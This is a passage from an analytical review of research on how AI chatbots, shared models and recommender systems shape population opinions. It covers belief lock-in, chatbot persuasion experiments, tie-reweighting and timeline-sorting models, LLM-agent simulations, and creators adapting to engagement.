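| 20 | 0.122 | 0.136 |

At H = 1.5, the majority has little advantage to correct, so the extra weight overshoots. At H = 5, the same weight removes more than half of the error. At H = 20, the groups hardly talk to each other, and the aggregator becomes the main route between them. The consensus then moves toward the aggregator's training share of 0.3, and the minority ends up with too much influence. A correction that works in one society can therefore fail in a more segregated one, even with the same training data.

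### One set of training weights or several

The last part of the paper compares one global aggregator with several local ones. There are now two topics, and each group has first-hand information about only one of them. For example, a farming region might know about soil and a port about shipping. The local aggregator for a topic trains only on the informed group, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. Acemoglu and colleagues' examples of local aggregators include local newspapers and specialised AI models.

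They prove that local aggregators improve learning on both topics at any updating speed, and that replacing them with a global aggregator makes learning worse on at least one topic. People who know nothing about a topic start with an opinion of 0, while the informed group's estimates average 1, so the error on a topic equals the influence of the uninformed group. A global aggregator uses the same training weights for both topics, so each group has the same influence on both. Giving the majority more influence therefore reduces the error on one topic and increases it by the same amount on the other, and the two errors always add up to 1.

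With n = 2 and H = 5, the errors without any aggregator are 0.24 on the majority's topic and 0.76 on the minority's. If each local aggregator updates at f = 0.5 and has a reliance of 0.5 in its own group and 0.2 in the other, the errors fall to 0.08 and 0.28, which reduces their total from 1 to 0.36.

The assumptions favour the local design, however. Local aggregators can use information about who is informed, but the global one is not allowed to. The theorem would not apply to a single chatbot that gave more weight to doctors on medicine and to engineers on bridges. The result is therefore an argument against using one set of training weights for everything, not against using a single large model. Uninformed people in the model also treat their ignorance as an opinion of 0 and pass it on, when in practice many would say they don't know.

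### Lock-in through double counting

People in Acemoglu's model get no new evidence, so early distortions unsurprisingly last. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that a shared model can lead a population to settle on a false belief even when people keep getting new evidence. They use "lock-in" for a state in which some beliefs become dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade.

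In one model, everyone takes a new, noisy measurement of an unknown number at every step and combines it with the AI's reported belief. The AI forms its belief from the users' beliefs. Each side discounts the other's stated confidence by some factor but otherwise treats the other's belief as independent evidence. But the AI's belief already contains the users' earlier evidence, so users count that evidence again and become more confident. The AI then learns from that confidence.

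Lock-in occurs if

(number of users) × (AI's trust in each user) × (each user's trust in the AI) > 1

On each round trip between the users and the AI, the weight of old evidence is multiplied by a factor equal to the number of users times the AI's trust in their beliefs times their trust in the AI. With 100 users and trust values of 0.1 for the AI and 0.2 for the users, the factor is 2. After ten round trips, the earliest measurements count about a thousand times over, while new ones enter at normal weight, so any error in the early measurements becomes permanent. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations at each of three values of this factor. At 0.9 the group's belief approached the truth, and at 1.1 it settled on a false value every time.

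They call this a relatively weak condition, since with 100 users it only requires the users' trust in the AI and the AI's trust in each user to be above 0.1. But they note that trust tends to shrink as groups grow. If the AI's trust in each of 100 users is 1/100, as it would be if the AI averaged their opinions, the product equals the users' trust in the AI. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. So the result depends heavily on whether a larger user base makes the AI more confident, and nobody has measured that for a real chatbot in these terms.

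The outcome combines error with a loss of diversity. It involves no polarisation, since the whole population becomes certain of the same thing.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in text, using GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, to play 100 people with opinions taken from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and an "authority" that summarised those opinions and reported the summary back. On all four topics, the simulated people converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the topic was whether history will judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg a failure for not leaving the US Supreme Court sooner, two camps with a combined average of about 0.5 became one group near 0.9 after 200 rounds.

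The lock-in simulation shows what language models do when told how much to trust an authority, and people may behave differently. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared such simulations with 391 people, who each rated their opinions on three topics before and after reading three Reddit comments on each. The models struggled to reproduce the resulting 1,173 belief updates. The lock-in simulation also never presents its characters with new evidence, so it cannot show whether their beliefs would withstand it.

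### What chatbot users write about

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They extracted the concepts in each conversation, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and picked out the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity is 1 if the concepts in a set of messages are all unrelated and 0 if they are identical.

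Overall, the diversity of these value-laden concepts fell over time among GPT-4 conversations and rose among GPT-3.5 conversations. Both changes were statistically significant.

They then looked at the dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. If newer versions had learned from people whom older versions had influenced, diversity might start to fall faster at each switch. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could examine. For the last GPT-3.5 switch, other measures gave weaker results, and one showed the opposite. When they followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for who was writing, all six measures suggested lower diversity after a switch, but only two results were statistically significant, with the main measure just short of significance (p = 0.07).

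Qiu and colleagues say they are not yet certain why diversity dropped. A new version of a model differs from the old one in many ways, and people may bring it different tasks even if it learned nothing from earlier users. The measure also tracks what people write about rather than what they believe, and someone who stops asking a chatbot about abortion may not have changed their mind about it. The data are compatible with a feedback loop, but they are weak evidence that chatbots narrow people's beliefs.

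### Experiments that measure beliefs

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) measured beliefs directly and found no narrowing. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of six chatbots, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed policy proposals with the chatbot, while a control group discussed travel. The 65 proposals came from earlier deliberative polls, in which randomly selected citizens read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question experts.

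People's answers changed by an average of 0.94 points on a 0-to-10 scale for questions about US politics and 1.30 points for questions about AI policy. These figures include ordinary inconsistency when people answer the same question twice. The standard deviation of beliefs rose by 0.11 points for politics and 0.10 for AI policy, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the deliberative polls. The rise was not significantly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07), so it does not establish that chatbots increase diversity. But the point estimates go against the idea that one conversation makes people think alike.

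The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican, which is closer to what most people mean by polarisation, also barely changed (0.03 points, p = 0.71), whereas it fell by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls. Policy questions rarely have a known right answer, so Hewitt and colleagues use the deliberative polls as the standard for judging error. Average opinions tended to move in the same direction after a chatbot conversation as they had after deliberation, and the control group showed no such pattern. If informed discussion brings people closer to sound views, then the chatbots did too, on average.

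The six chatbots had very similar effects, so a population that uses several chatbots may in effect be consulting a single shared model. People who switched between them would gain little variety if all of them shift opinions the same way.

The influence can also reach people outside the conversation. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 83 participants in which a chatbot that consistently opposed people's arguments shifted their opinions more than one that reinforced them. Participants who talked to the reinforcing chatbot were more likely to adopt an agreeable style in later conversations with other people. Chatbots trained on user approval may lean toward reinforcement, and their main social effect could then be on how people talk to each other afterwards. The sample is small, though, and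 the finding about later conversations concerns participants' style, not the opinions of the people they talked to.

All of this assumes that a chatbot gives everyone roughly the same answers. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for more varied chatbots, warns of "manufactured consensus" but also notes that small changes in a user's wording can produce large ideological changes in the reply. Two users with different views who phrase their questions differently may therefore each get an answer close to their own opinion. That would entrench existing beliefs without making the population more uniform. The agenda also cites preliminary evidence that chatbot messages that contradict people's views can reduce their hostility toward the other side, partly because people see chatbots as less biased than human sources. A shared model could lower hostility without changing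 the spread of opinions.

None of these experiments includes retraining, so they test the model's effect on people but not people's effect on the next model. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension, which researchers could run without a company's help, that would alter chatbot answers for randomly chosen users. They think AI companies are best placed to test the whole loop, because companies can randomise what users see and follow the same users for longer.

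## Ranking and suggested contacts that change whom people hear

A platform can influence opinions without adding content of its own. It changes how much weight people give each other when it shows more posts from one friend and fewer from another, or suggests a new contact. Some models predict that these changes drive people's opinions apart, while others with the same rule for how opinions change predict that they bring opinions closer together.

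### Adjusting ties to reduce disagreement

Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, model a platform that tries to spare its users disagreement, on the theory that people engage more with posts they agree with. Opinions lie between −1 and 1 and follow a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen rule in which the innate opinion counts as much as one tie of weight 1:

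x_i(next) = (x_i* + Σ_j w_ij · x_j(now)) / (1 + Σ_j w_ij)

The weights no longer add up to 1. A person whose ties have a total weight of 9 has a peer susceptibility of 0.9, so people with more contacts are easier to influence.

Opinions first settle under this rule. The platform then chooses new weights that minimise total disagreement, the sum of w_ij · (x_i − x_j)² over all pairs, and the cycle repeats. Each user's total weight must stay the same, since otherwise the platform would delete every tie. A budget limits how much the weights can change by capping the square root of the summed squared changes at a set fraction of the square root of the summed squared original weights. If all ties start out equal, a budget of 0.5 lets the platform replace about one tie in eight.

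Chitra and Musco applied this to 556 people who posted in Reddit's politics forum and 548 Twitter users who discussed the 2013 Delhi election. With a budget of 0.5, the variance of opinions rose about 700-fold on Reddit and 60-fold on Twitter.

Increases this large are possible only because the users nearly agreed to begin with. Variance on this scale cannot exceed 1, so a 700-fold rise means it started below 1/700, which corresponds to a standard deviation of less than 0.04. On Twitter, the standard deviation started below 0.13. In a synthetic network that Chitra and Musco use as an illustration, changing 20% of the tie weight raised the variance by 180%.

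The estimates of innate opinions are also shaky. Chitra and Musco estimated expressed opinions from the wording of posts, then solved the equation for the innate ones. The average Reddit user has 32 ties, so a user with an expressed opinion of 0.05 whose contacts average 0 gets an innate opinion of 0.05 + 32 × 0.05 = 1.65, which they cap at 1. A small error in estimating expressed opinions can therefore make a moderate look like an extremist moderated only by friends. Twitter users had about 13 ties each, which may be part of the reason the effect was smaller there.

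### Fragile consensus

Chitra and Musco explain the sensitivity with a network of two equal camps whose innate opinions are −1 and 1. On average, opinions in such a network settle at

x = x* / (1 + 2 × number of contacts in the other camp)

The formula omits the number of contacts in a person's own camp because people who already agree do not change each other's opinions under an averaging rule. In the table, which applies the formula, disagreement is the sum of squared differences between one person's opinion and those of their contacts.

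| Contacts in the other camp | Distance from neutral | Variance | Disagreement per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Chitra and Musco call the state shown in the upper rows a "fragile consensus". A few ties between the camps keep the population's opinions close together, and variance rises steeply as those ties disappear.

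The last column explains a result they found surprising. On Reddit, disagreement rose for every budget below 0.7, even though the platform's goal was to reduce it. The platform chooses weights as if opinions will not change, much as retraining a model takes the latest data as fixed. Once it has weakened the ties between camps, opinions drift apart, and the remaining ties carry more disagreement than before. Total disagreement falls only when hardly any contact is left.

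Real feeds change how much people hear from different accounts, but the measured changes are modest. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* found that for 51 far-left participants, the ranking amplified posts from far-left friends by 22% and reduced those from right-leaning accounts by 11%, though the reduction was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the two-camp formula, an 11% cut from ten outside contacts moves opinions from 0.048 to 0.053.

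As a remedy, Chitra and Musco add a penalty of 0.2 times the sum of squared tie weights to the platform's objective. Because each user's total tie weight is fixed, the penalty is smallest when attention is spread evenly, so it discourages large changes to a few ties. With the penalty, variance rose by at most 4% and disagreement by at most 5%, whatever the budget.

I would be wary of calling this a slight change to the platform's incentives.

 

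On Reddit, the average squared difference between two users was initially at most 0.003, while the penalty on a single tie of weight 1 is at least 0.2. The penalty therefore almost completely outweighs the original goal, so a platform would need some other reason to accept the penalty.

According to Wu and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues (2024) also represent recommendations as changes to tie weights. This is hard to compute on a large platform, because a timeline can connect any two users and a million users form 500 billion pairs. One way to reduce the computation is to describe the timeline by each user's interest in, say, 100 topics and each author's influence in them, which replaces the full table of weights with 200 million numbers. Standard matrix algebra then gives the opinions users settle on, using about one calculation per topic on the much sparser friendship network, plus a small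 correction.

### Sorting the timeline

*Modelling opinion dynamics in the age of algorithmic personalisation* (Perra and Rocha, 2019) models a network with fixed ties, where the platform only selects which friends' posts each user sees. Each of 100,000 users holds opinion A or B. When users become active, they post their opinion and then read a timeline of up to 20 posts. If 30% of those posts favour A, the user adopts A with probability 0.3.

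Perra and Rocha compared four ways of filling the timeline: at random, oldest first, newest first, and posts that match the user's current opinion first. When the population started evenly split between opinions A and B, the overall split stayed even under all four. When A started at 20%, it stayed there under the first three, since the age of a post has nothing to do with its opinion. Putting matching posts first cut A's share to between 6% and 9% after 500 steps. A user with opinion B who has 20 matching posts waiting, enough to fill the timeline, sees nothing else and cannot switch. Users with opinion A less often have that many matching posts, so they remain exposed to B.

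Opinions sorted locally while the totals stayed stable, as in the population model of Lanzetti and colleagues. In networks where a person's friends tend to know each other, like-minded neighbourhoods formed even though the overall split remained 50–50. These clusters can also protect a minority. With A at 20%, neighbourhoods where almost everyone held A became about a hundred times as common as in the random starting arrangement. Networks with a few very well-connected users formed fewer clusters, because those users hear from too many people for the filter to hide one side.

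Deliberately promoting A had a far larger effect than any sorting rule. When the platform replaced a random 10% of the posts each user saw with posts for A, A rose from 20% to a majority within about 150 steps, and by step 500 almost everyone held it. Each time users update, the share holding B shrinks by about a tenth, so five updates bring it from 80% to below half. The median user becomes active only about once in 30 steps, so five updates take about 150 steps.

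B loses completely only because people in the model have no views of their own to return to, so nothing replenishes B's support. Suppose instead that 20% of people innately favored A, and that innate opinions counted for half of each decision. The same nudge would then raise A's share only to 27%, or to 58% if innate opinions counted for a tenth.

*Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2024) studies a stricter filter, which hides everyone whose opinion differs from the user's by more than a threshold. The users would average their opinions with anyone's, yet the population behaves exactly as in the Hegselmann–Krause model and ends in consensus or in separate clusters. The recommender imposes the limit on whom people listen to that bounded confidence models attribute to closed minds. In *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization*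 (Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2019), people already have such limits, and an algorithm that favours similar partners adds to the fragmentation.

### Suggesting new contacts

"People you may know" features add ties. Wang and Kleinberg (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Relevance and Conflict in Online Social Link Recommendations*, use the same opinion rule as Chitra and Musco and prove that a new tie can never increase conflict, which they define as disagreement between contacts plus the summed squared distances from the average opinion. A new tie of weight 1 reduces conflict by

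(x_i − x_j)² / (1 + network distance between i and j)

where the opinions are those before the tie forms, and the distance is smaller when more routes connect the two people.

Two strangers with innate opinions of −1 and 1 and no other contacts start 2 apart, so a tie between them reduces conflict by 4/3, from 2 to 2/3. Their opinions move to −1/3 and 1/3. But disagreement rises from 0 to 4/9, because they had nobody to disagree with before. Wang and Kleinberg acknowledge the paradox that suggestions that reduce conflict by their measure could make people's social lives more stressful.

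For a given topic, the new ties that reduce conflict most join people who are close in the network but far apart in opinion. Averaged over many possible topics, the best ties join different clusters that already have some contact. Relevant suggestions, meaning those users are likely to accept, sometimes reduce conflict too. Wang and Kleinberg tested 13 recommendation algorithms on real networks, and some, but not all, of the more accurate ones also reduced conflict more.

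Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021), in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, model the most familiar kind of suggested contact, a person with many mutual friends. In their model, these suggestions create networks in which opinions polarise, even though nobody is trying to avoid disagreement. In modelled populations where contact with the other side draws some people closer and pushes others away, connecting people with few mutual friends moderates opinions.

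Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues, including Santos, extend this model in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (2026). Each user in turn accepts one suggested contact and, because attention is limited, drops an existing one at random. Suggestions depend on mutual friends, similarity of opinion, or a mixture of the two. An exponent controls how strongly similarity counts. At 3, a candidate with four mutual friends is about 64 times as likely to be suggested as one with a single mutual friend, while at 0.5 the candidate is only twice as likely.

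Both kinds of similarity produced polarisation when they influenced suggestions strongly enough. Suggestions based on opinion split the network into two camps of similar size with no ties between them. When suggestions were based on mutual friends, similarity had to count for more before the network broke up, and the result was one large majority and many small groups. *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026) found similar fragments in a model where people hold one of two opinions and reconnect only to friends of friends.

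Dantas Franco and colleagues also found that opinions stayed relatively mild when contact suggestions were based mostly on similarity of opinion, with a weak preference for mutual friends. Their rule for opinions explains this result.

### The same tie under two opinion rules

In that rule, opinions have no fixed endpoints, and people slowly forget the topic unless others bring it up:

x_i(next) = 0.99 · x_i(now) + 0.1 · average of tanh(0.3 · x_j(now)) over contacts

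The tanh function limits the influence of contacts with extreme opinions. When contacts hold mild opinions, agreement makes people more extreme. For example, someone at 1 whose contacts are all at 1 moves to 1.02. A connected population with fixed or random ties reaches consensus close to 10 or −10, the most extreme values the rule allows.

Under this rule, two equal camps on opposite sides can coexist only if people have at least about 73% of their contacts in their own camp. Below that, a small imbalance eventually tips everyone to one side. At 80%, the camps settle near 5.6 and −5.6, and with no contact between them they reach almost 10 and −10. The mild outcome that Dantas Franco and colleagues found therefore arose because the two camps restrained each other, and opinions would have been more extreme if people had agreed more.

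This makes it possible to compare the models on identical changes. Everyone starts with seven contacts in their own camp and three in the other:

| Change | Averaging with innate opinions of −1 and 1 | Reinforcing rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | Camps at −0.14 and 0.14 | Everyone near 10, or everyone near −10 |
| Replace one outside contact with one from the same camp | Camps at −0.20 and 0.20 | Camps near −5.6 and 5.6 |
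| Add two contacts from the same camp | Camps at −0.14 and 0.14 | Camps near −4.3 and 4.3 |

Under averaging, the outcome depends on whether a new contact replaces an old one. Chitra and Musco assume that it does, while Wang and Kleinberg assume that it doesn't, so they reach opposite conclusions from the same opinion rule. Under the reinforcing rule, like-minded contacts can split the population even when nobody loses an existing contact. They also make the population less extreme, so a study would find harm if it measured only the spread of opinions and improvement if it measured only their extremity.

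Other work confirms that the opinion rule matters. *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions* cites a study by Mäs and Bischofberger, which found that whether personalisation polarises people depended largely on the underlying model. The choice of recommendation principle also matters. *Auditing the Effect of Social Network Recommendations on Polarization* (Ramaciotti Morales and Cointet, 2021) kept to DeGroot averaging on Twitter networks and found that some recommendation principles increased polarisation and others reduced it.

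In all the models of suggested contacts described here, users accept every suggestion. Real users choose which suggestions to accept, though a field experiment discussed later found that a feed did change whom people followed.

### Language-model agents instead of equations

Since so much depends on the opinion rule, one alternative is to let language models decide how simulated people respond. *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) does this with 100 agents. Each agent has a position on remote work, from −1 to 1 in 11 steps, and a level of stubbornness. At each time step, one agent writes a post of one to three sentences. The model then receives the post and a description in words of each reader's position and stubbornness, and picks the reader's new position.

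The researchers compared two ways of recommending. One added 200 ties before the start, which raised the average number of contacts from five to nine. The other left the network unchanged and showed each post to four extra people. For each, they chose people either by shared contacts or by a combination of network closeness and similar opinions.

After 200 steps, the variance of opinions averaged 0.64 without recommendations. Recommendations raised it by 0.05 to 0.12 and raised extremity from 0.80 to between 0.90 and 0.92. All these increases were statistically significant over ten runs, and the two ways of recommending had similar effects.

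Part of the increase came from agents reading more posts with recommendations, about 18 each on average instead of 10. When Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues stopped the runs at equal numbers of posts read, the variance was only 0.04 to 0.08 above the baseline, and extremity was 0.05 to 0.07 above it. Very large numbers of recommendations sometimes lowered the final variance, perhaps because they exposed agents to more opposing opinions.

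These agents add ties without losing any, as in Wang and Kleinberg's theorem, yet their opinions spread out. The instructions help explain why, because they tell the model that an agreeing post can strengthen a reader's view and that a strongly opposing one can provoke resistance. These instructions are still an opinion rule, written in English, and the model fills in the details. In separate tests of three models, readers became more extreme after a milder post from their own side in 18% to 23% of cases, and moved further from an opposing post in 27% to 40%.

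Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues argue that their agents capture effects that numerical models miss, such as the influence of contacts within a person's own camp. The averaging models they tested do miss these effects, but the reinforcing rule above produces such an effect with a single equation. *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* reports another parallel with that rule. Agents that chose their own contacts formed like-minded clusters, while one camp came to dominate when the network was random or static.

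The effect of tone is a better reason to use agents. Adding one dismissive sentence to a post, without changing its position, cut the average movement of disagreeing readers toward the writer from 0.23 to 0.06. An equation that takes only the position as input cannot represent this. Agents are useful for finding possible effects like this one, and for checking whether a result still holds when the opinion rule changes.

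These simulations cannot establish how people respond. Language models have trouble reproducing real changes of opinion, as described earlier, and they are also biased. Averaged over all combinations of reader and post, GPT-4.1-mini shifted opinions by 0.022 in favour of remote work and a DeepSeek model shifted them by 0.029 against it. The agents also keep no memory of a post after reacting to it, so the simulations cannot capture how people grow tired of a topic or come to distrust a particular friend.

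## Creators who adapt to what is recommended

The models of single users and populations fix the supply of content in advance. Rossi and colleagues' recommender always has items at −1 and +1, and Davidson and Ye set the number of stances. On a real platform, people make the content, and many of them watch what does well. De Pasquale and colleagues describe creators who move toward emotional, sensational or easily shared formats because these get more engagement.

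In *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024) model a system in which users drift toward content they like and creators drift toward users who respond well. If every creator has some chance of reaching every user, the system almost always ends with everyone in one group or in two opposed groups.

### Positions on a circle

An opinion in this model is a direction. Each user and creator has a position on a circle if there are two issues, or on the surface of a sphere if there are more. The match between a user and a creator is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they agree on everything, 0 if they are at a right angle and −1 if they are opposites. Users like anything less than 90° from their own position and dislike anything further away. Every position is equally far from the centre, so the model can show opinions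 clustering, but it can't show anyone being neutral or becoming more extreme.

In each round, the recommender gives every user one creator by the same softmax rule as in Davidson and Ye, with a probability proportional to exp(selectivity × match). At a selectivity of 1, a perfectly matched creator is about seven times as likely to appear as an opposite one. Users and creators then update:

x(next) = x + b · reaction · y, rescaled to length 1

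y(next) = y + e · (average of ±x over the creator's audience), rescaled to length 1

Here x is the user's position, y the creator's, b the platform susceptibility and e the creator's responsiveness. The reaction is positive for liked content and negative for disliked content, so disliked content pushes the user away. In the creator's update, users who like the content count positively and users who dislike it count negatively.

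Lin and colleagues define consensus as all users and creators being close to a single position, and bi-polarisation as each being close to either one position or its exact opposite. They count consensus as a special case of bi-polarisation, so their result that such systems polarise includes the case where everybody agrees.

### Two creators and four users

In this example, creators A and B are on the circle, with two users at A's position and two at B's. Reactions are +1 or −1, with b = 0.2 and e = 0.1. Under mixed recommendations, one user from each pair sees the creator on their own side and the other sees the rival, then they swap in the next round. The table shows the angle between the two creators.

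| Recommendations | Creators start 60° apart | Creators start 120° apart |
|---|---|---|
| Best match only, any number of rounds | 60° | 120° |
| Mixed, after 1 round | 55° | 125° |
| Mixed, after 4 rounds | 42° | 138° |
| Mixed, after 20 rounds | 8° | 172° |

When creators A and B start 60° apart, a user at A's position likes B's content and moves 9° toward it. A's audience now includes one of B's users, who likes A's content, so A moves about 2° toward B's side. B likewise moves toward A's side. When the creators start 120° apart, the same recommendations provoke dislike, so users and creators move away from the other side by the same amounts. Mixed recommendations therefore lead to either agreement or opposite camps, depending on where the creators began. If the algorithm recommends only the best matches, nobody moves, because every user sees a creator who shares their position.

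### Why attempts to add diversity fail

Once the system is close to consensus or bi-polarisation, it stays there. Lin and colleagues prove that from almost any starting point, some finite sequence of recommendations leads there. If every creator can reach every user with at least some fixed positive probability, that sequence can occur, and over unlimited time it eventually will. The proof requires b to be below one half and, when reactions are +1 or −1, e to be at most half of b. In simulations that broke these conditions, the groups still collapsed in nearly every run.

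The theorem does not specify how long collapse takes. With 50 creators and a selectivity of 1, each creator has at least a 0.27% chance of reaching a given user. The proof requires every user to receive a particular recommendation in the same round, and for 100 users the guaranteed probability of this is only about 10⁻²⁵⁷ per round. The evidence that collapse can be fast comes from the simulations, which ran for 1,000 rounds.

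Platforms often add random recommendations to broaten what people see or to learn about their interests. Lin and colleagues cite Yahoo and the Chinese video app Kuaishou as examples. Random recommendations guarantee the minimum probability that the theorem requires. They also give different creators more similar audiences, so the creators move in more similar directions. In the click model of Rossi and colleagues, increasing the share of random recommendations always reduces the distortion of a user's opinion, but the items in that model cannot change in response.

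Adding a bonus for variety to the ranking score fails for the same reason. In simulations that took their starting positions from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, a larger bonus increased the average distance between creators but also brought the system closer to bi-polarisation. A platform that tracked only this average could mistake a split into two camps for diversity, because the average is about 1 for two equally large opposite camps and 0 for a single camp.

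### Restricting recommendations to the best matches

Many large platforms first shortlist relevant items and then recommend only from that list. If the list holds the 5 best matches out of 50 creators, ten groups of five creators can last indefinitely, because users in one group never see creators from another.

Lin and colleagues tested shortlists with 50 creators and 100 users in ten dimensions, repeating each simulation 100 times. Their main measure is the average absolute match between creators, which is 1 in both consensus and bi-polarisation. Feed variety is how much the recommended content varies for a single user. These are the results at a selectivity of 1:

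| Creators on the shortlist | Average absolute match | Feed variety |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (no restriction) | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

Fifty creators at random positions would also score about 0.27, so a shortlist of one keeps creators about as varied as random placement would. But each user sees only one kind of content. The unrestricted system has the most varied feeds, and its score of 0.42 is what two equally large, opposite camps would produce. Users in those camps get about 12% of their recommendations from the other side, and these recommendations push them further from it.

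Short lists prevent a split into two opposed camps by preserving many separate ones. A population in ten isolated groups is still highly clustered by the definition used for the other models, so it is a stretch to say that short lists reduce polarisation. Lin and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off between variety for each user and variety across the system.

When the algorithm excluded only the content that users would dislike, using a cutoff at 90°, the average absolute match was 0.97 and the average distance between creators was only 0.13, so most runs must have ended near consensus. This cutoff removes the recommendations that push people apart and keeps those that pull them together. A stricter cutoff at 45° preserved much more variety, with a match of 0.30 and a distance of 1.38.

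The MovieLens simulations had 2,000 users and 2,000 creators. At a selectivity of 1, the average absolute match fell from 1.00 without a shortlist to 0.41 with a shortlist of 500 creators and 0.20 with a shortlist of ten. Only the starting positions came from real ratings, and the simulation generated all later changes in users and creators.

### What changes when the supply moves

In the small example, the users would still cluster if the creators' positions were fixed. With A and B 60° apart, mixed recommendations would bring all four users to within about 3° of the midpoint. With A and B 120° apart, the users would end up in opposite camps even though the creators were not opposites. But the original content would still exist, so the platform could spread the users out again by changing its algorithm. If the creators had converged too, the platform would have no different content to recommend.

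Creators' adaptation can also protect users' opinions if users have anchors, unlike the users in Lin and colleagues' model. In the earlier examples on the scale from −1 to 1, a user with an innate opinion of 0.3 moved to 0.6 when the content stayed at 0.9, but remained at 0.3 when the content matched their current opinion. A creator who simply follows this user therefore causes no lasting change in the user's opinion. If the creator has an equally strong anchor at 0.9, the user ends at 0.5 and the creator at 0.7. With a larger audience, a creator without an anchor ends at the audience's average innate opinion and draws its members halfway toward that average, which makes the audience more uniform without shifting its average.

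*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) adds a social network and anchors for both users and creators to the model of Lin and colleagues. Lin and colleagues found less clustering when they held some dimensions of users' positions fixed, and suggest this as one reason why real platforms are less polarised than their theorem predicts.

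Other work lets creators adapt but keeps users' preferences fixed. In *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022), creators compete for limited attention by choosing content that the algorithm ranks highly. When the algorithm explores more, its recommendations are less selective, and a creator's expected exposure rises almost in proportion to the content's average match with all users. Every creator then has a reason to aim for the same average taste. Less exploration encourages specialisation, because a creator can win a small group's attention by matching its tastes closely. Random recommendations can therefore reduce the variety of content even if nobody's opinion changes.

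### Evidence that creators respond

The best evidence on whether creators behave like this concerns how much they post. Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, analysed an experiment with 4.9 million Twitter users. For two weeks, Twitter showed the posts of randomly chosen users more often. On average, each additional like, retweet or similar response led the recipient to write 0.042 more tweets, an increase of 0.10%. A small minority of users responded strongly, and most barely changed their behaviour.

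The experiment did not measure whether people changed their positions, but the mix of opinions posted can shift even if they do not. If posts from one side get more engagement, people on that side may post more. Lin and colleagues leave out this effect, since their creators all stay on the platform and differ only in position.

Creators also change their content when a ranking rewards it. Goren and Tennenholtz (2021), in *Driving the Herd*, organised competitions in which publishers had an incentive to rank highly in a search engine. By adjusting the ranking, the researchers could steer the documents' topics, length and use of search terms. *CHASE* (2026) used language models as the publishers, which rewrote documents over 20 rounds for a fixed ranker that was also a language model. As the documents changed, so did the relationship between their rank and quality. Neither study measured political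 opinions.

Politicians have more at stake in their positions than competitors in a ranking experiment. Schöll, Gallego and Le Mens studied 1.5 million tweets by Spanish members of parliament and found that the members paid more attention to issues that had earned them likes and retweets. Women received more positive feedback for writing about gender, which contributed to their specialising in the subject. The politicians adapted their choice of topic, which they could do without changing their opinions.

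The evidence that creators adapt their tone to engagement is weaker. *Feedback dynamics in Politics* (Formentin, 2025) used almost 1.6 million tweets by politicians in Britain, Spain and Greece to predict how positive their later tweets would be, based on their current tone and on retweets of positive and negative posts. On British data, the prediction error was 13% lower than for a forecast that the tone would stay the same. But the correlation between current and later tone was only 0.42, so a forecast that ignored retweets and moved the current tone partway back to its average should reduce the error by about 16%. The improvement therefore does not show that politicians respond to engagement.

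Creators who do respond can change in constructive ways. *From Attention to Dialogue* examined more than 1.1 million cross-party interactions involving American state legislators. After highly visible exchanges with the other party, legislators were more likely to engage across party lines again, and used more causal reasoning and positive language when they did. This association does not establish that the attention caused the change.

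Shen (2025), in *Platforms as Editors*, comes closest to testing whether a recommender changes the political slant of what creators publish. The study compared newspapers' Facebook posts with the print headlines for the same articles, scoring slant by how often Democrats and Republicans in Congress used each phrase. In July 2022, Facebook announced a change to reduce political content in feeds. In the three weeks before the announcement, each extra point of slant in the print headline went with a further 0.71 points of difference between post and headline, compared with 0.41 in the three weeks after. Views per post fell by about 27%, but engagement per view did not change significantly, which suggests that editors were responding to the algorithm rather than to a sudden change in readers' tastes.

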